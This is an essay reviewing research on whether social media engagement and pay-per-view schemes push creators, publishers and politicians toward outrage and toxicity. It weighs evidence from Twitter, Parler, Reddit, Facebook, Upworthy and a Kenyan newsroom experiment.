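Politicians became ruder after stretches in which rudeness had brought them unusually many likes (*b* = 3.51) or retweets (*b* = 4.34). This result comes from a Granger causality test, which shows that one series helps predict another but, despite its name, does not establish causation. The effect also looks small. If the reward was measured using the logarithm of likes, as in the paper's other analyses, going from no reward for rudeness to the average reward would predict an increase of less than a tenth of a point, on the 100-point scale, in the rudeness of the next 50 tweets.

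Motte gives another reason to doubt that such a process would continue indefinitely. Toxic tweets earned extra engagement only for politicians whose usual toxicity was below the median. Those who were already harsh got no extra engagement but kept posting toxic tweets, so they must have had other motives. One may be votes, since voting intentions for a representative rose by 2.4 percentage points in the week after an unusually toxic burst, then fell back. A politician who responded only to polls could easily post the same tweets as one who responded only to likes.

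Politicians who treat likes as approval are probably misreading them. Frimer and colleagues had people outside Twitter evaluate tweets, and those people rated the tweets with more likes lower. The researchers' explanation is that uncivil tweets reach more people. Users retweet them far more often, partly for entertainment, and even a small share of a very large audience can produce a lot of likes. Uncivil tweets had fewer likes per retweet than civil ones. An agent that maximized the raw number of likes would make the same mistake, and dividing likes by views would be an easy way to reduce it.

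### Hate on Parler and Gab

The communication researcher Joseph Walther has proposed that people post hate largely to win approval from like-minded users. *Online likes for toxic social media posts prompt more and more hateful messages* (2023), published in The Conversation, explains this idea to a general audience. If he is right, approval for hateful posts should lead to more of them. Jiang and colleagues, including Walther, found support for this on Twitter, where users became more toxic after receiving approval, especially retweets. Evidence from two lightly moderated networks is much less favorable to this idea.

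Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analyzed about 110 million messages by 4 million users of Parler, a network popular with American conservatives. They counted a message as hate speech if it contained any of 1,598 slurs and similar terms, and about 3 percent of messages did. They asked whether a user who got more upvotes for hate speech than usual went on to post more or less of it. Parler users could write posts, which went out to their followers, and comments, which were replies in a conversation.

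| Interval | Hate in later posts | Hate in later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Next message | Less | Very slightly less |
| Next week | More | More |
| Next month | No clear link | No clear link |
| Next three months | No clear link | Less |
| Next six months | No clear link | Less |

All of these effects are tiny. When a hateful post got one standard deviation more upvotes than its author was used to, the odds that the next post was hateful fell by 4 percent. A 20 percent chance, for example, would drop to 19.4 percent. Upvotes were very unevenly distributed. The median message got one and the most popular got 240,000, so a few viral messages may strongly influence the estimates.

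Markowitz and Taylor suggest that upvotes take time to accumulate, so people often write their next message before they have seen much approval, but have seen it by the following week and respond to it. This would explain the lack of an increase in the next post, but not a decrease. A general weakness of these records is that they show how many likes a post eventually received, not how many its author had seen before writing again. For an AI agent, the operator's logs could show how many it had seen.

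The increase in the following week may have nothing to do with learning. The weekly analysis adds up all the upvotes on a user's hateful messages, and someone who posts twice as much hate will tend to collect twice as many upvotes. A two-week burst of hate would then produce a positive link between the first week's upvotes and the second week's hate, even if the user never looked at the upvotes. Brady and colleagues and Frimer and colleagues adjust for earlier outrage or incivility to guard against this. The model that Markowitz and Taylor describe includes no such adjustment.

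Comparing different users gives a more consistent result. Those who got more upvotes for hate also posted more hate over the next week, month, three months and six months. But we would see the same pattern if users who already posted a lot of hate attracted audiences that upvoted it, and nobody changed their behavior.

The results for toxicity, measured by a separate classifier, differ again. Upvotes on hateful comments predicted more toxic comments over the following week and month, but upvotes on hateful posts did not predict more toxic posts over any period. Downvotes, which existed only for comments, made the relationship between upvotes and later hate more negative at every interval from a week to six months. At six months, that relationship was already negative, so downvotes strengthened it. In a July 2025 version of the paper, Markowitz and Taylor had reported that upvotes on hateful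 posts were unrelated to hate in the next post or in the following week. Reanalyzing the same platform's messages produced a positive effect for one of these and a negative effect for the other, so I would put little weight on either.

*How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) followed the users behind a thousand hateful posts on Gab, a network particularly tolerant of such content, through 1.2 million posts. Likes and supportive replies led to less toxicity in the short term, as did getting no response. Dislikes, which were rare, were followed by more hateful posts for the next three months. The study, which Walther also co-authored, concludes that the results challenge the social approval theory.

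Part of the decline may be regression to the mean. Suppose a user's toxicity varies around an average of 0.3 and a researcher picks a post that scored 0.8. The next post will probably score closer to 0.3 whether people like the first one or ignore it. If a study starts from hateful posts, calmer ones will therefore tend to follow, which could help explain the decline after both approval and silence but not the increase after dislikes. Perhaps dislikes provoke people, or perhaps users already in a fight both collect dislikes and keep fighting.

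### Other reasons why likes might predict later posts

A food-safety scandal might break on a Monday and stay in the news until Thursday. Mara, the owner of the cooking channel, posts an angry video on Monday and gets far more likes than usual because her viewers are angry too. More details come out on Tuesday, and she posts two more angry videos. Her likes on Monday predict her anger on Tuesday, but she would have posted the same videos even if she hadn't seen the likes.

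Brady and colleagues checked for this by allowing outrage to vary from day to day for everyone in the sample, and their result held. This accounts for events that affect all users alike, but not for a scandal that only cooks care about, which raises both likes and anger among them. Comparing tweets from the same week, as Motte does, removes slower changes in a politician's popularity, but a scandal can begin and end within a week.

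Slow changes in a creator can have the same effect as news. If Mara is becoming more political for reasons of her own, she will gradually attract followers who enjoy political videos. Her political videos will get more likes, and she will then make more of them because she was already becoming more political. Adjusting for her past output helps only if the trend is visible in it.

The records also leave out people who stopped posting. The study by Brady and colleagues included only users who kept a public profile for at least three months after the initial collection of tweets, so it excludes anyone who tried outrage, got no response and deleted the account. Markowitz and Taylor suspect that some Parler users left after periods of high approval, which could help explain why the positive link fades over longer intervals. One remedy is to study participation directly, as *Assessing How Hate,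 Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2024) does by examining how counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate, affects newcomers' participation in online hate communities.

Shared events and gradual drift make likes look more powerful than they are, while misclassified tweets probably make them look weaker, as does studying people who finished most of their learning years ago. The small positive effects measured on Twitter could therefore be overestimates or underestimates, and we could not find out which from a larger sample of the same kind.

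### Do audiences capture professional creators?

People who make a living from an audience have more reason than most to give it what it wants, and critics call the result audience capture. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting* (2026), a study of climate coverage, defines it as media outlets adjusting to an increasingly vocal and demanding segment of their audience. In the popular version of the claim, this segment also pulls creators toward more extreme content.

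Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, tested this with a year of viewing histories from a panel of American adults. In August 2021 and August 2022, the panel members answered surveys about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their views on issues such as abortion and immigration. Among those with enough viewing data, 52 people had become markedly more extreme and 286 had not. The 34 channels that the first group watched unusually intensively used 40 percent more angry language than 203 channels that appealed less to that group. However, 70 percent of the angrier channels were news channels, compared with 34 percent of the others, and we would expect news channels such as Fox or MSNBC to use angrier language than an entertainment channel such as *The Kelly Clarkson Show*, regardless of who watches them.

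Chandio and Nithyanand tested whether creators lead their audiences or follow them. They compared daily averages of the language in videos that channels published and in videos that panel members watched, using Granger tests for six features, including anger, grievance and hostility toward outsiders. For the group that became more extreme, what channels published predicted what people later watched on three features. What people watched predicted what channels later published only for anger, where each predicted the other about three days ahead. They conclude that creators mostly lead and that anger is the exception, where audience capture may be at work.

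The pattern was reversed for stable viewers. Their viewing predicted later production on two features, but production did not predict their viewing on any. If the tests are right, ordinary audiences influence creators at least as much as radicalizing ones do.

The tests are shaky. Six of the 24 reached the usual 5 percent threshold, when chance alone would produce about one. But for each test the paper reports the time lag with the lowest *p*-value. If the researchers tried five lags per test and the lags were independent, chance would produce about five significant results. The lags overlap, so the number expected by chance would be between one and five. News also complicates the results, since anger rose by 71 percent on the 34 channels and by 49 percent on the others in the quarter when Russia invaded Ukraine. The study also averages across channels, so it cannot show whether any single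 creator changed in response to viewers.

Case studies can follow a single creator, though researchers tend to choose people who became notorious. *Alex, DO NOT BACKPEDAL ON SANDY HOOK!* (Jurg, Tuters and Picone, 2024) examined 1.8 million comments on the YouTube channel of Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist. Jones had promoted the claim that the 2012 Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting, which killed 20 children, was a hoax. In 2017, under legal and financial pressure, he partly retracted it in a television interview. A close reading of 1,423 comments that mentioned Sandy Hook showed fans shaming him for backing down and demanding that he stay true to the story and to his rebellious character.

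In this case, the audience resisted a move toward moderation. The pressure is well documented, but its effect on Jones is not, and he had already retracted part of the claim even though he knew his audience. If audiences mainly discourage creators from moderating, a creator could end up at an extreme without ever being rewarded for becoming more extreme. A lagged regression would miss this effect, because a creator whose position stays the same shows no change to predict.

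An audience can also change after the creator does. *'Conspiracy theories should be called spoiler alerts'* (2024) compares comments on videos by Russell Brand, a comedian turned political influencer, from before and after Brand took up skepticism about Covid. The commenters' views shifted to the right. Existing fans may have changed their minds, or new ones may have replaced them. Someone who looked only at the later period would see that Brand and the audience agreed, and could wrongly conclude that the audience had influenced Brand.

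Some creators do describe acting on what they think the platform rewards. In interviews for *The Pin of Shame* (2025), a study of creators who pin hostile comments to the top of their comment sections, several said they considered engagement when deciding how to handle such comments. Some believed that ranking algorithms "love" negative comments and would recommend a post with a contentious thread to more people. A creator who acts on this belief can make a comment section more hostile without changing the post itself. The statistical tests described above would miss this because they measure only the language of people's own messages and videos.

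Audiences may also reward different things in professional work than in a tweet. Ghasemi, Astvansh and Sepehri (2026) analyzed 33,598 podcast episodes published on YouTube between 2019 and 2024. Engagement depended more on how often the emotional tone flipped between positive and negative than on how positive, negative or intense it was overall. They did not test whether hosts adapt to what listeners reward. A host who did adapt would alternate between positive and negative tones, and a measure of average anger might show no change.

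## Experiments that changed how much attention creators received

When Mara posts more angry videos about a food-safety scandal after the first ones do well, her records cannot show whether the likes or the scandal prompted her. A platform could find out by giving extra attention to a randomly chosen half of many thousands of creators. The scandal would affect both groups alike, and so would any slow drift toward politics, even if nobody had measured it. If the groups' behavior then differed by more than chance would explain, the extra attention would be the cause.

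### The Twitter boost

A platform cannot randomly assign real likes, because users decide what they like, and Mummalaneni and colleagues considered fake likes unacceptable. Their experiment randomized visibility instead. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of tweets from 1.6 million users by 16, enough to move a tweet from, for example, 300th to 100th place in someone's feed. Another 3.2 million users got no boost. Twitter did not yet display view counts, so boosted users could notice the extra engagement but not the boost itself.

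Boosted users averaged 724 likes, retweets and replies during the two weeks, compared with 269 for the others. In the following two weeks, they spent six more minutes on Twitter, an increase of 1 percent, and wrote 0.7 more tweets than the usual 38.

These figures describe the effect of a boost, and the researchers wanted the effect of a single like, retweet or reply. They used the coin flip as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the outcome only by changing the cause of interest. If the flip affected people's time on Twitter only through engagement, then the extra engagement must account for all of the extra minutes, and we can divide one by the other:

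5.976 extra minutes ÷ 455.6 extra engagements = 0.013 minutes, or about 0.8 seconds per engagement

The word "only" is the weak point, because boosted users may also have gained followers, who could have kept them on Twitter for other reasons. The researchers found no sign that this distorted the estimate, but they could not rule it out.

Their preferred estimate is 8.4 seconds per engagement, ten times as large. The simple division gives the most weight to users whose engagement rose the most. If nine people each get one extra like, a tenth gets 991, and all ten respond by staying ten seconds longer, dividing 100 seconds by 1,000 likes gives 0.1 seconds per like, but the ten individual effects average 9 seconds per like. The Twitter data were about as lopsided. The median user received eight engagements in both groups, so a minority with very large gains produced most of the difference in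 the averages. The researchers therefore used a machine-learning method to estimate each user's effect from past activity, location and other characteristics, and then averaged the effects.

Most users did not change their behavior significantly. The most responsive 1 percent each added more than 2.12 minutes per engagement, about 19 times as much as the median user. A quarter of the estimates were clearly negative, perhaps because engagement put some people off or because individual estimates are noisy. Responsive users tended to have older accounts and to use Twitter less regularly. In Brady and colleagues' Twitter records, by contrast, feedback predicted less additional outrage among people who had tweeted for longer, though feedback may affect minutes and outrage differently.

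Geography may also partly explain the top 1 percent. In the fitted model, living in Mexico adds 1.94 minutes per engagement, whereas no other country listed adds more than 0.2. Many of the most responsive users may therefore live in Mexico, and the effect there may come from a local event or a quirk of the model, so it would be risky to treat these users as a personality type that craves likes.

One extra engagement led users to post 0.042 more tweets on average, or one more tweet for every 24 extra engagements. It also led them to give other users about 0.1 more engagements. If every recipient responded in the same way, the chain would add 0.1 engagements, then 0.01, then 0.001, for a total of about 0.11, so engagement would not keep growing.

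### Going viral, and comments from bots

*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) reports much larger effects. It analyzes two billion posts on Reddit, a network of discussion forums where most users are anonymous and earn nothing. Srinivasan compared people before and after their first viral post with people who had written a randomly chosen ordinary post. A post counted as viral if it received at least 21 net upvotes, which put it in the top fifth. In the month after their first viral post, people wrote 183 percent more posts per day than before, though they had been writing only about one a month. Among 9,000 TikTok creators, output rose by 190 percent.

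Nobody randomized who went viral. Srinivasan argues that the attention caused the increase in posting, because posting jumped the day after the viral post and then faded, whereas growing skill would have raised it gradually. But a burst of enthusiasm for Reddit could also make posting jump and then fade, and the authors who went viral had begun to post slightly more two days before the viral post.

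Authors whose posts received 21 to 26 upvotes increased their output about as much as those whose posts received more than 531. If the upvotes caused these increases, a few likes for a beginner will produce more new posts than hundreds of extra likes for someone who already has an audience.

Srinivasan also ran a randomized experiment in which a program watched Reddit forums for new posts and gave 2 percent of roughly 90,000 authors either three or six short, positive comments. The rest were the control group. A language model wrote the comments, and over a thousand bot accounts posted them. None of the authors knew that the comments came from an experiment. Receiving three comments led authors to post about 15 percent more over the next week, but receiving six had no effect.

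Srinivasan's explanation is that six quick comments looked suspicious. Other users downvoted them more often, and replies were 61 percent more likely to accuse them of coming from bots, although such accusations were rare. Authors who got well-received comments posted more than those who got poorly received ones. But the coin flip determined only how many comments an author got, not how people received them, so friendly forums might produce both fewer downvotes and more posts.

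Srinivasan originally planned to treat 100,000 authors and to give random upvotes as well as comments. Reddit's anti-manipulation systems kept banning the bots, so Srinivasan dropped the upvotes and used a much smaller sample. The experiment ran in forums for things like cat pictures and two-sentence horror stories and avoided news and politics, so the comments had little outrage to encourage.

### Extra traffic for small creators

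*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) reports the most direct test of what a video platform can do. For two weeks in 2022, a large Asian short-video platform gave more weight in its ranking system to videos from about 480,000 randomly chosen creators with fewer than 1,000 followers. Viewers saw these creators' videos 266 percent more often than those of the control group. The creators made 5.87 percent more videos, uploaded on 2.89 percent more days and replied more often to comments on their own videos.

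Exposure therefore rose by a factor of 3.7 and output by a factor of 1.06. If each doubling of exposure has the same proportional effect, one doubling increases the number of videos by about 3 percent. Similarly, in a Facebook experiment that Srinivasan cites, 10 percent more feedback led to 0.7 percent more posts, or about 5 percent more per doubling. These randomized effects are far smaller than the near-tripling after a viral post. Part of the gap may be real, since a first hit is more memorable than a gradual rise in views, but part probably comes from comparing people who already differed.

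The video platform shares revenue with its creators, so the result could reflect their enjoyment of an audience, their hope of income, or both. The boosted creators also gained new followers nearly four times as fast as the others. The effect on output was larger for creators who already had more views, the opposite of what the Reddit pattern would suggest.

What people see may also affect how much they post. Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes an experiment in which a video platform stopped recommending some very popular creators to a random group of users. Those users watched 1.34 percent less but uploaded 2.71 percent more videos, even though the platform had not given their videos any extra attention. Perhaps seeing very popular creators makes ordinary people feel that their own videos aren't worth posting.

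### Whether creators repeat what won

Experiments with awards have examined both how much creators produce and whether they repeat themselves. Burtch and colleagues bought Reddit Gold, an award that users can give one another, and gave it anonymously to about 900 randomly chosen posts over two months. According to *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), an early version of their work, the recipients posted more afterwards, and their new posts resembled the ones given the award on three measures of text similarity.

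If Mara won an award for "You are ruining your lentils", we would expect from this result that she would make more videos like it. Those videos might share its topic, lentils, or its scolding tone. The text measures pick up overlap in words and topics, so if someone won for a post about gardening and then wrote five more about gardening, those posts could count as similar whatever their tone.

An experiment by Huang, Kaul and Narayanan on a digital art network found the reverse. *Novelty in Content Creation* reports that artists recognized at random went on to make images that differed more from both the winning image and their earlier work. Artists may take recognition as permission to experiment because their peers value originality, while Reddit users may take it as a request for more. Or an award from another user may mean something different from recognition by the network. The two experiments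 differ in so many ways that it is hard to explain their opposite results, but they show that rewarding creators does not always lead them to repeat the rewarded work.

### Rewarding outrage in the laboratory

Brady and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 120 people, that randomly assigned participants to feeds with different tones. Participants joined a simulated Twitter network and scrolled through 12 real tweets about subjects such as immigration and health insurance. For half of them, nine of the 12 tweets expressed outrage and showed about 250 likes each, while the other three showed about 25. The other half saw only neutral tweets. Everyone then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet on the same subject, reposted their choice, and immediately saw how many likes it got. They received a bonus payment that depended on their total likes.

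In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes for every participant. In the second, tweets earned more likes if they matched the tone that had dominated the participant's feed. The percentages below are converted from the odds that Brady and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Feed | Tone that earned more likes | First choice was outraged | Rise in the odds of choosing the rewarded tone, per trial |
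|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mostly outraged | Outraged | 83% | 4% |
| First | Neutral | Outraged | 37% | 10% |
| Second | Mostly outraged | Outraged | 84% | 3% |
| Second | Neutral | Neutral | 39% | 6% |

The feed had a large effect before participants received any likes, and participants then learned from the likes. In the first experiment, the fitted odds imply that a typical participant who had seen the neutral feed went from choosing outrage 37 percent of the time to about 90 percent by the last trial. Participants who had seen the outraged feed changed less, which Brady and colleagues take as evidence that norms partly replace trial and error, as in their Twitter records.

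Participants who saw the outraged feed could learn both that outrage was normal and that it got ten times as many likes. Someone who only wanted the bonus would choose an outraged tweet first regardless of the norm, so the experiment can't separate copying what others post from choosing what gets likes.

In the second experiment, people learned to choose neutral tweets when those tweets earned more, and they learned at least as fast as others learned to choose outrage. This suggests that the process may be reversible.

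Both experiments made learning unusually easy. The researchers told participants to work out what users of the network liked, paid them to get likes and gave them immediate feedback. The rewarded tone usually earned ten times as many likes as the other, whereas on the real Twitter, politicians' tweets that were more uncivil by a typical amount got 23 percent more likes. Participants also chose between ready-made tweets instead of writing their own, which is an easier way to express outrage and may feel less personal. All of them were liberals reading liberal tweets, and none had a reputation to lose. The experiments show that likes can cause people to choose outrage, but not how much of the outrage on a real network comes from likes.

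An AI agent might work under similar conditions, with no followers who know it personally and instructions from its operator to get as many likes as possible. The laboratory results may therefore be a better guide to agents than to people.

### More posts or angrier posts

The large field experiments measured how much people posted, and only the small laboratory ones measured whether they changed their tone. The two are easy to confuse because more posting can produce more angry content even when creators' tone doesn't change. Suppose a creator makes 100 videos a year, 20 of them angry, and extra traffic leads her to make 106. If her tone stays the same, about 21 of them will be angry.

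Srinivasan measured quality by upvotes per post on Reddit and by likes per view on TikTok, where the measure rose by 20 percent after a viral video. Reports that quality held steady therefore don't rule out a shift to sensationalism, because a creator who got more likes by becoming sensationalist would have been counted as improving.

Mummalaneni and colleagues report only how many tweets the boosted Twitter users wrote, not the tone of those tweets. An outrage classifier could have scored the roughly 63 million tweets these users wrote in the two weeks after the boost. The researchers also counted likes, retweets and replies equally, so an angry reply counted as much as a compliment.

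Even a full analysis of those tweets would not have shown whether rewarding anger makes people angrier, because the boost applied to everything a user wrote. If Mara's calm videos usually get 50 likes and her angry ones get 100, doubling her audience gives them 100 and 200. The angry videos still get twice as many likes, but their lead has grown from 50 to 100. She would become angrier if she responded to the difference and stay the same if she responded to the ratio. To isolate the effect of rewarding anger, a platform would have to reward it separately.

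A boost in likes could also make the average post on a platform angrier without changing anyone's tone, if the people who respond by posting more are angrier than the rest.

### What a field experiment on tone would need

A platform could randomly divide its creators into three groups and boost only angry posts in the first, only calm posts in the second, and a random selection of posts in the third. If all three groups received the same total extra attention, any difference in their later tone would come from which posts the platform had boosted. The platform would need to keep observing creators after the boost ended, record when each one saw the likes, and count those who quit.

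It would also need an enormous sample. The number of posts required in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the share of outraged posts and *d* is the change to be detected. (This gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5 percent threshold.) If rewards raised the share from 5 to 5.15 percent, a relative increase of 3 percent, each group would need about 340,000 posts. With a classifier that misjudges a quarter of both outraged and neutral posts, the requirement grows to about 5.7 million. Posts by the same person tend to be alike, which pushes it higher still. Twitter's experiment was big enough, but few researchers could recruit such a sample themselves.

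Brady and colleagues warn that manipulating moral and political behavior on a real network raises ethical problems, especially since most Twitter users don't know that researchers can study their tweets. They suggest recruiting people who agree in advance that researchers may change the feedback on their posts. Boosting only calm posts would avoid encouraging anger, but it wouldn't show whether people respond equally to rewards for outrage.

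No field experiment published by late 2026 appears to have randomized the reward for an angry post. Several have changed the tone of posts by other means. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes a 2017 study in which bots replied to people who had posted racist tweets, and racism declined when the bots had certain kinds of profiles. This study comes closest to randomizing the reward because it varied a social response to people's posts, though that response was a reply rather than a like. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports that people posted less toxic content after an experiment hid toxic posts by others from their feeds.

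*Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) tested norms that encouraged curiosity on an independent social platform, with and without supporting features. Both versions made posts slightly less toxic, though toxicity was already low, and neither had a detectable effect on comments. This shows that tone on a live platform can shift during an experiment, so a similar test of likes might also detect a change.

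Researchers without a platform's cooperation can study changes the platform made to its own rewards. Goto and Tsuru (2025), in *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*, use two such changes on a Japanese question-and-answer site to study whether seeking approval spreads toxicity. The site first added a like button and later tied the ratings to money. Because the site did not assign these changes randomly, the comparison depends on the assumption that users would otherwise have followed similar trends. However, such a study can observe people reacting to real likes and real money on subjects they chose themselves.

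## What publishers and creators did when platforms changed the metric or the pay

Publishers, political parties and full-time creators follow a platform's rules closely, because a new ranking formula can cut their audience within weeks. A rule change can therefore serve as a natural experiment. The reward changes on a known date, usually for reasons unrelated to any one creator, and researchers can compare what people published before and after. But platforms tend to change a rule for everybody at once, which leaves no comparison group that went through the same elections and scandals under the old rule.

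### Facebook's 2018 formula

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor interaction among friends and family over passive viewing, a goal the company called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) also describe a commercial motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article about Facebook's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

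The new scoring system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a fuller reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Suppose that one of Mara's recipes gets 500 likes and 10 comments, while a video scolding people who rinse their pasta gets 200 likes and 60 comments. The recipe wins on likes, but with one point per like and 30 per comment, it scores 800 and the scolding video 2,000. The order flips once a comment is worth more than six likes, even though the viewers have not changed. In the earlier example of two producers who benefit from angry replies, extreme positions became the better strategy once an angry reader was worth more than one like. At 30 points per comment, that happens when just over one in thirty angry readers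 comments.

In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." A BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly every white person supposedly makes had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If Facebook's formula treated every comment as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed had an interest in getting the formula changed, since its traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018.

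In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 percent because of the new formula. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that "you use what works." Polish parties also spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report on the same research trip, republished in Stars and Stripes (2021).

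These accounts show why people thought they had changed, which counts of likes and posts cannot. But the Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate, and nobody has published a count of its posts. Parties also had a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks. Poland held local elections in October 2018 and was preparing for European elections in May 2019, so its parties might have become more negative anyway. In Spain, the security firm Constella Intelligence counted 43 percent more insults and threats on public political pages over 15 months, but that period began in fall 2017, during the clashes over Catalan independence and before the formula changed.

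Outside analyses mostly measured which posts did well. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had risen on Facebook. They could have risen even if publishers had not changed what they wrote. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a shift toward Republican groups in late 2018, although Democratic parties posted more often. The researchers said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. In December 2017, weeks before the main announcement, Facebook had also begun to demote posts that beg for likes and comments, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret.

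Some publishers did not adapt to the formula. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that, after years of shifting policies, the change convinced them they could no longer rely on Facebook for traffic. If the publishers who gave up were the ones least willing to provoke readers, the posts in the feed would have become angrier on average even if the remaining publishers changed nothing.

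### When Facebook weakened the formula

Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes. One removed the boost for posts that the ranking model predicted would get comments or shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, this reduced the spread of false content about civic and health topics, and Facebook adopted it for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg declined to extend it more broadly if that would reduce engagement. The company also cut the general weight on reshares that year, and in August 2021 it expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

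Facebook then reduced political content further. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a decline in news visibility to these later changes. In January 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would show more political content again.

If the 2018 formula made publishers more negative, weakening it should have made them less negative. A change at Facebook in July 2022 allows a partial test, because newspapers write separate headlines for print and the web. News events such as scandals affect both versions, while Facebook's ranking mainly affects the web version. After Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in people's feeds, U.S. newspapers' online headlines moved significantly closer to their print headlines in political slant, but the difference in sentiment did not change.

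This is better evidence than the parties' recollections that publishers respond to Facebook's ranking, but they responded by changing their slant. The negative tone of online headlines may never have depended much on Facebook, or search engines and other networks may have kept rewarding it. The 2022 change also came more than four years after the formula, and newsrooms may take longer to drop a habit than to form one.

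### What Upworthy's readers clicked

Readers might also favor negative headlines wherever they see them. Upworthy's headline tests can show whether they do, because the site randomly chose which of a story's headlines each visitor saw. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) drew on 22,743 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, with about 105,000 headline variations and more than 370 million impressions (single showings of a headline to a visitor). The researchers dropped tests that had not varied the headline and merged duplicates, which left 12,448 tests with 205 million impressions to analyze.

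In an average-length headline of about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent, both in relative terms. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39 percent of the people who saw it, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42 percent, which is 32 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions.

The results for particular emotions do not point to outrage as the reason negative words raised clicks. Sad words raised clicks, joyful and, unexpectedly, fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect. A larger share of moral words lowered clicks by more than a comparable increase in negative words raised them. In an exploratory analysis, however, an outrage score that combined two basic emotions was associated with more clicks, so the question is still open.

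Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for reading, which is private. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 43,932 of the headlines and found that words about group identity add to the effect of negative words.

These findings show what readers reward, but not whether editors adapt to it, and Upworthy's editors would have found the pattern hard to learn from their own tests. The average headline in the analysis received about 3,800 impressions. If two headlines differed only by one negative word, the more negative one would win about 55 percent of tests of that size. The sample-size formula given earlier for field experiments implies that a reliable test would need about 2.1 million impressions per headline. An editor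 looking at one test at a time would see mostly noise, but Robertson and colleagues found the pattern by pooling thousands of tests, and a model trained on the records could learn it too.

In Upworthy's headline tests, 2.83 percent of all words were positive and 2.62 percent were negative, although negative words got more clicks. Its writers may have been slow to learn this, or they may have held back because the company presented itself as a positive outlet. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines per story and chose the most promising for testing, so the harshest drafts may never have reached readers.

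### Paying journalists by the click

In *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned freelance writers at a Kenyan news site to different contracts for five months from September 2017. A control group of 72 writers kept the usual 100 Kenyan shillings, a little under a dollar, for each published article. Another 74 earned nothing for an article with fewer than 400 views. If an article reached 400, they earned 125 shillings per thousand views for the first 800 views and 12 shillings per thousand after that. An article with 800 views therefore earned the same 100 shillings as before, and one with 4,500 views earned about 144.

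Writers picked their own topics, and the editors who approved articles did not know who had which contract. Everyone could see the view counts, so the comparison separates the effect of paying for views from the effect of seeing them.

| Outcome | Effect of pay per click |
|---|---|
| Articles published per day | 74% fewer |
| Views per article | About three times as many |
| Views per writer per day | 107% more |
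| Share of articles about politics | Up 33 percentage points |
| Local reporting | Down 19 percentage points |
| Positive words in headlines | 17% fewer |
| Tone of the article text | 58% more negative |

A quarter as many articles with three times the views each would bring in less traffic than before, but daily views doubled. The figures presumably conflict because the averages give different weight to writers who published often and those who nearly stopped.

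The writers on the new contract earned 54 percent more per article but 49 percent less overall. Those who disliked risk cut their output notably, while those who enjoyed it hardly did. A program that writes at almost no cost would have no such reason to cut its output. The political share of the writers' articles roughly doubled, but they wrote so much less that the site received fewer political articles. For every 100 articles a control writer produced, 35 of them about politics, a writer paid by the click would have produced 26, of which about 18 were political.

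The random assignment shows that the payment scheme caused the more negative tone, but not how. Kenya's Supreme Court had just annulled the August presidential election and ordered a new one, so political stories were unusually popular and probably grim. A writer who switched from covering village schools to covering the disputed election would sound more negative even if he wrote about each subject the same way as before. The evidence that articles also became more toxic was only suggestive, and they had almost no toxicity to begin with.

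The experiment also let 71 writers choose their contract, and about 31 percent of them chose pay per click. Many who could have attracted readers stayed with the flat rate. Creators can also choose whether to join a social platform's program that pays by the view, so those who join may be more willing to chase views than the writers in Kenya who had no choice of contract.

### X's payments for impressions

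X began paying creators in 2023. TechSpot reported at the time that the money came from ads in the reply threads under their posts and depended on impressions. An argument under a post could therefore create more room for ads. X later based payments on impressions from verified users, most of whom pay for a subscription. In January 2026, according to PPC Land, it more than doubled the payment pool.

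Techpoint Africa describes Nigerian creators who post deliberately controversial opinions about marriage or tribal divisions to draw angry replies. Before recent cuts, they earned roughly $8.50 per million verified impressions, so making $100 took nearly 12 million. Such small sums are more likely to attract people with low incomes or very large output than to change what a journalist in New York posts. The payments could have increased provocation by drawing in new accounts, without making any existing creator more provocative.

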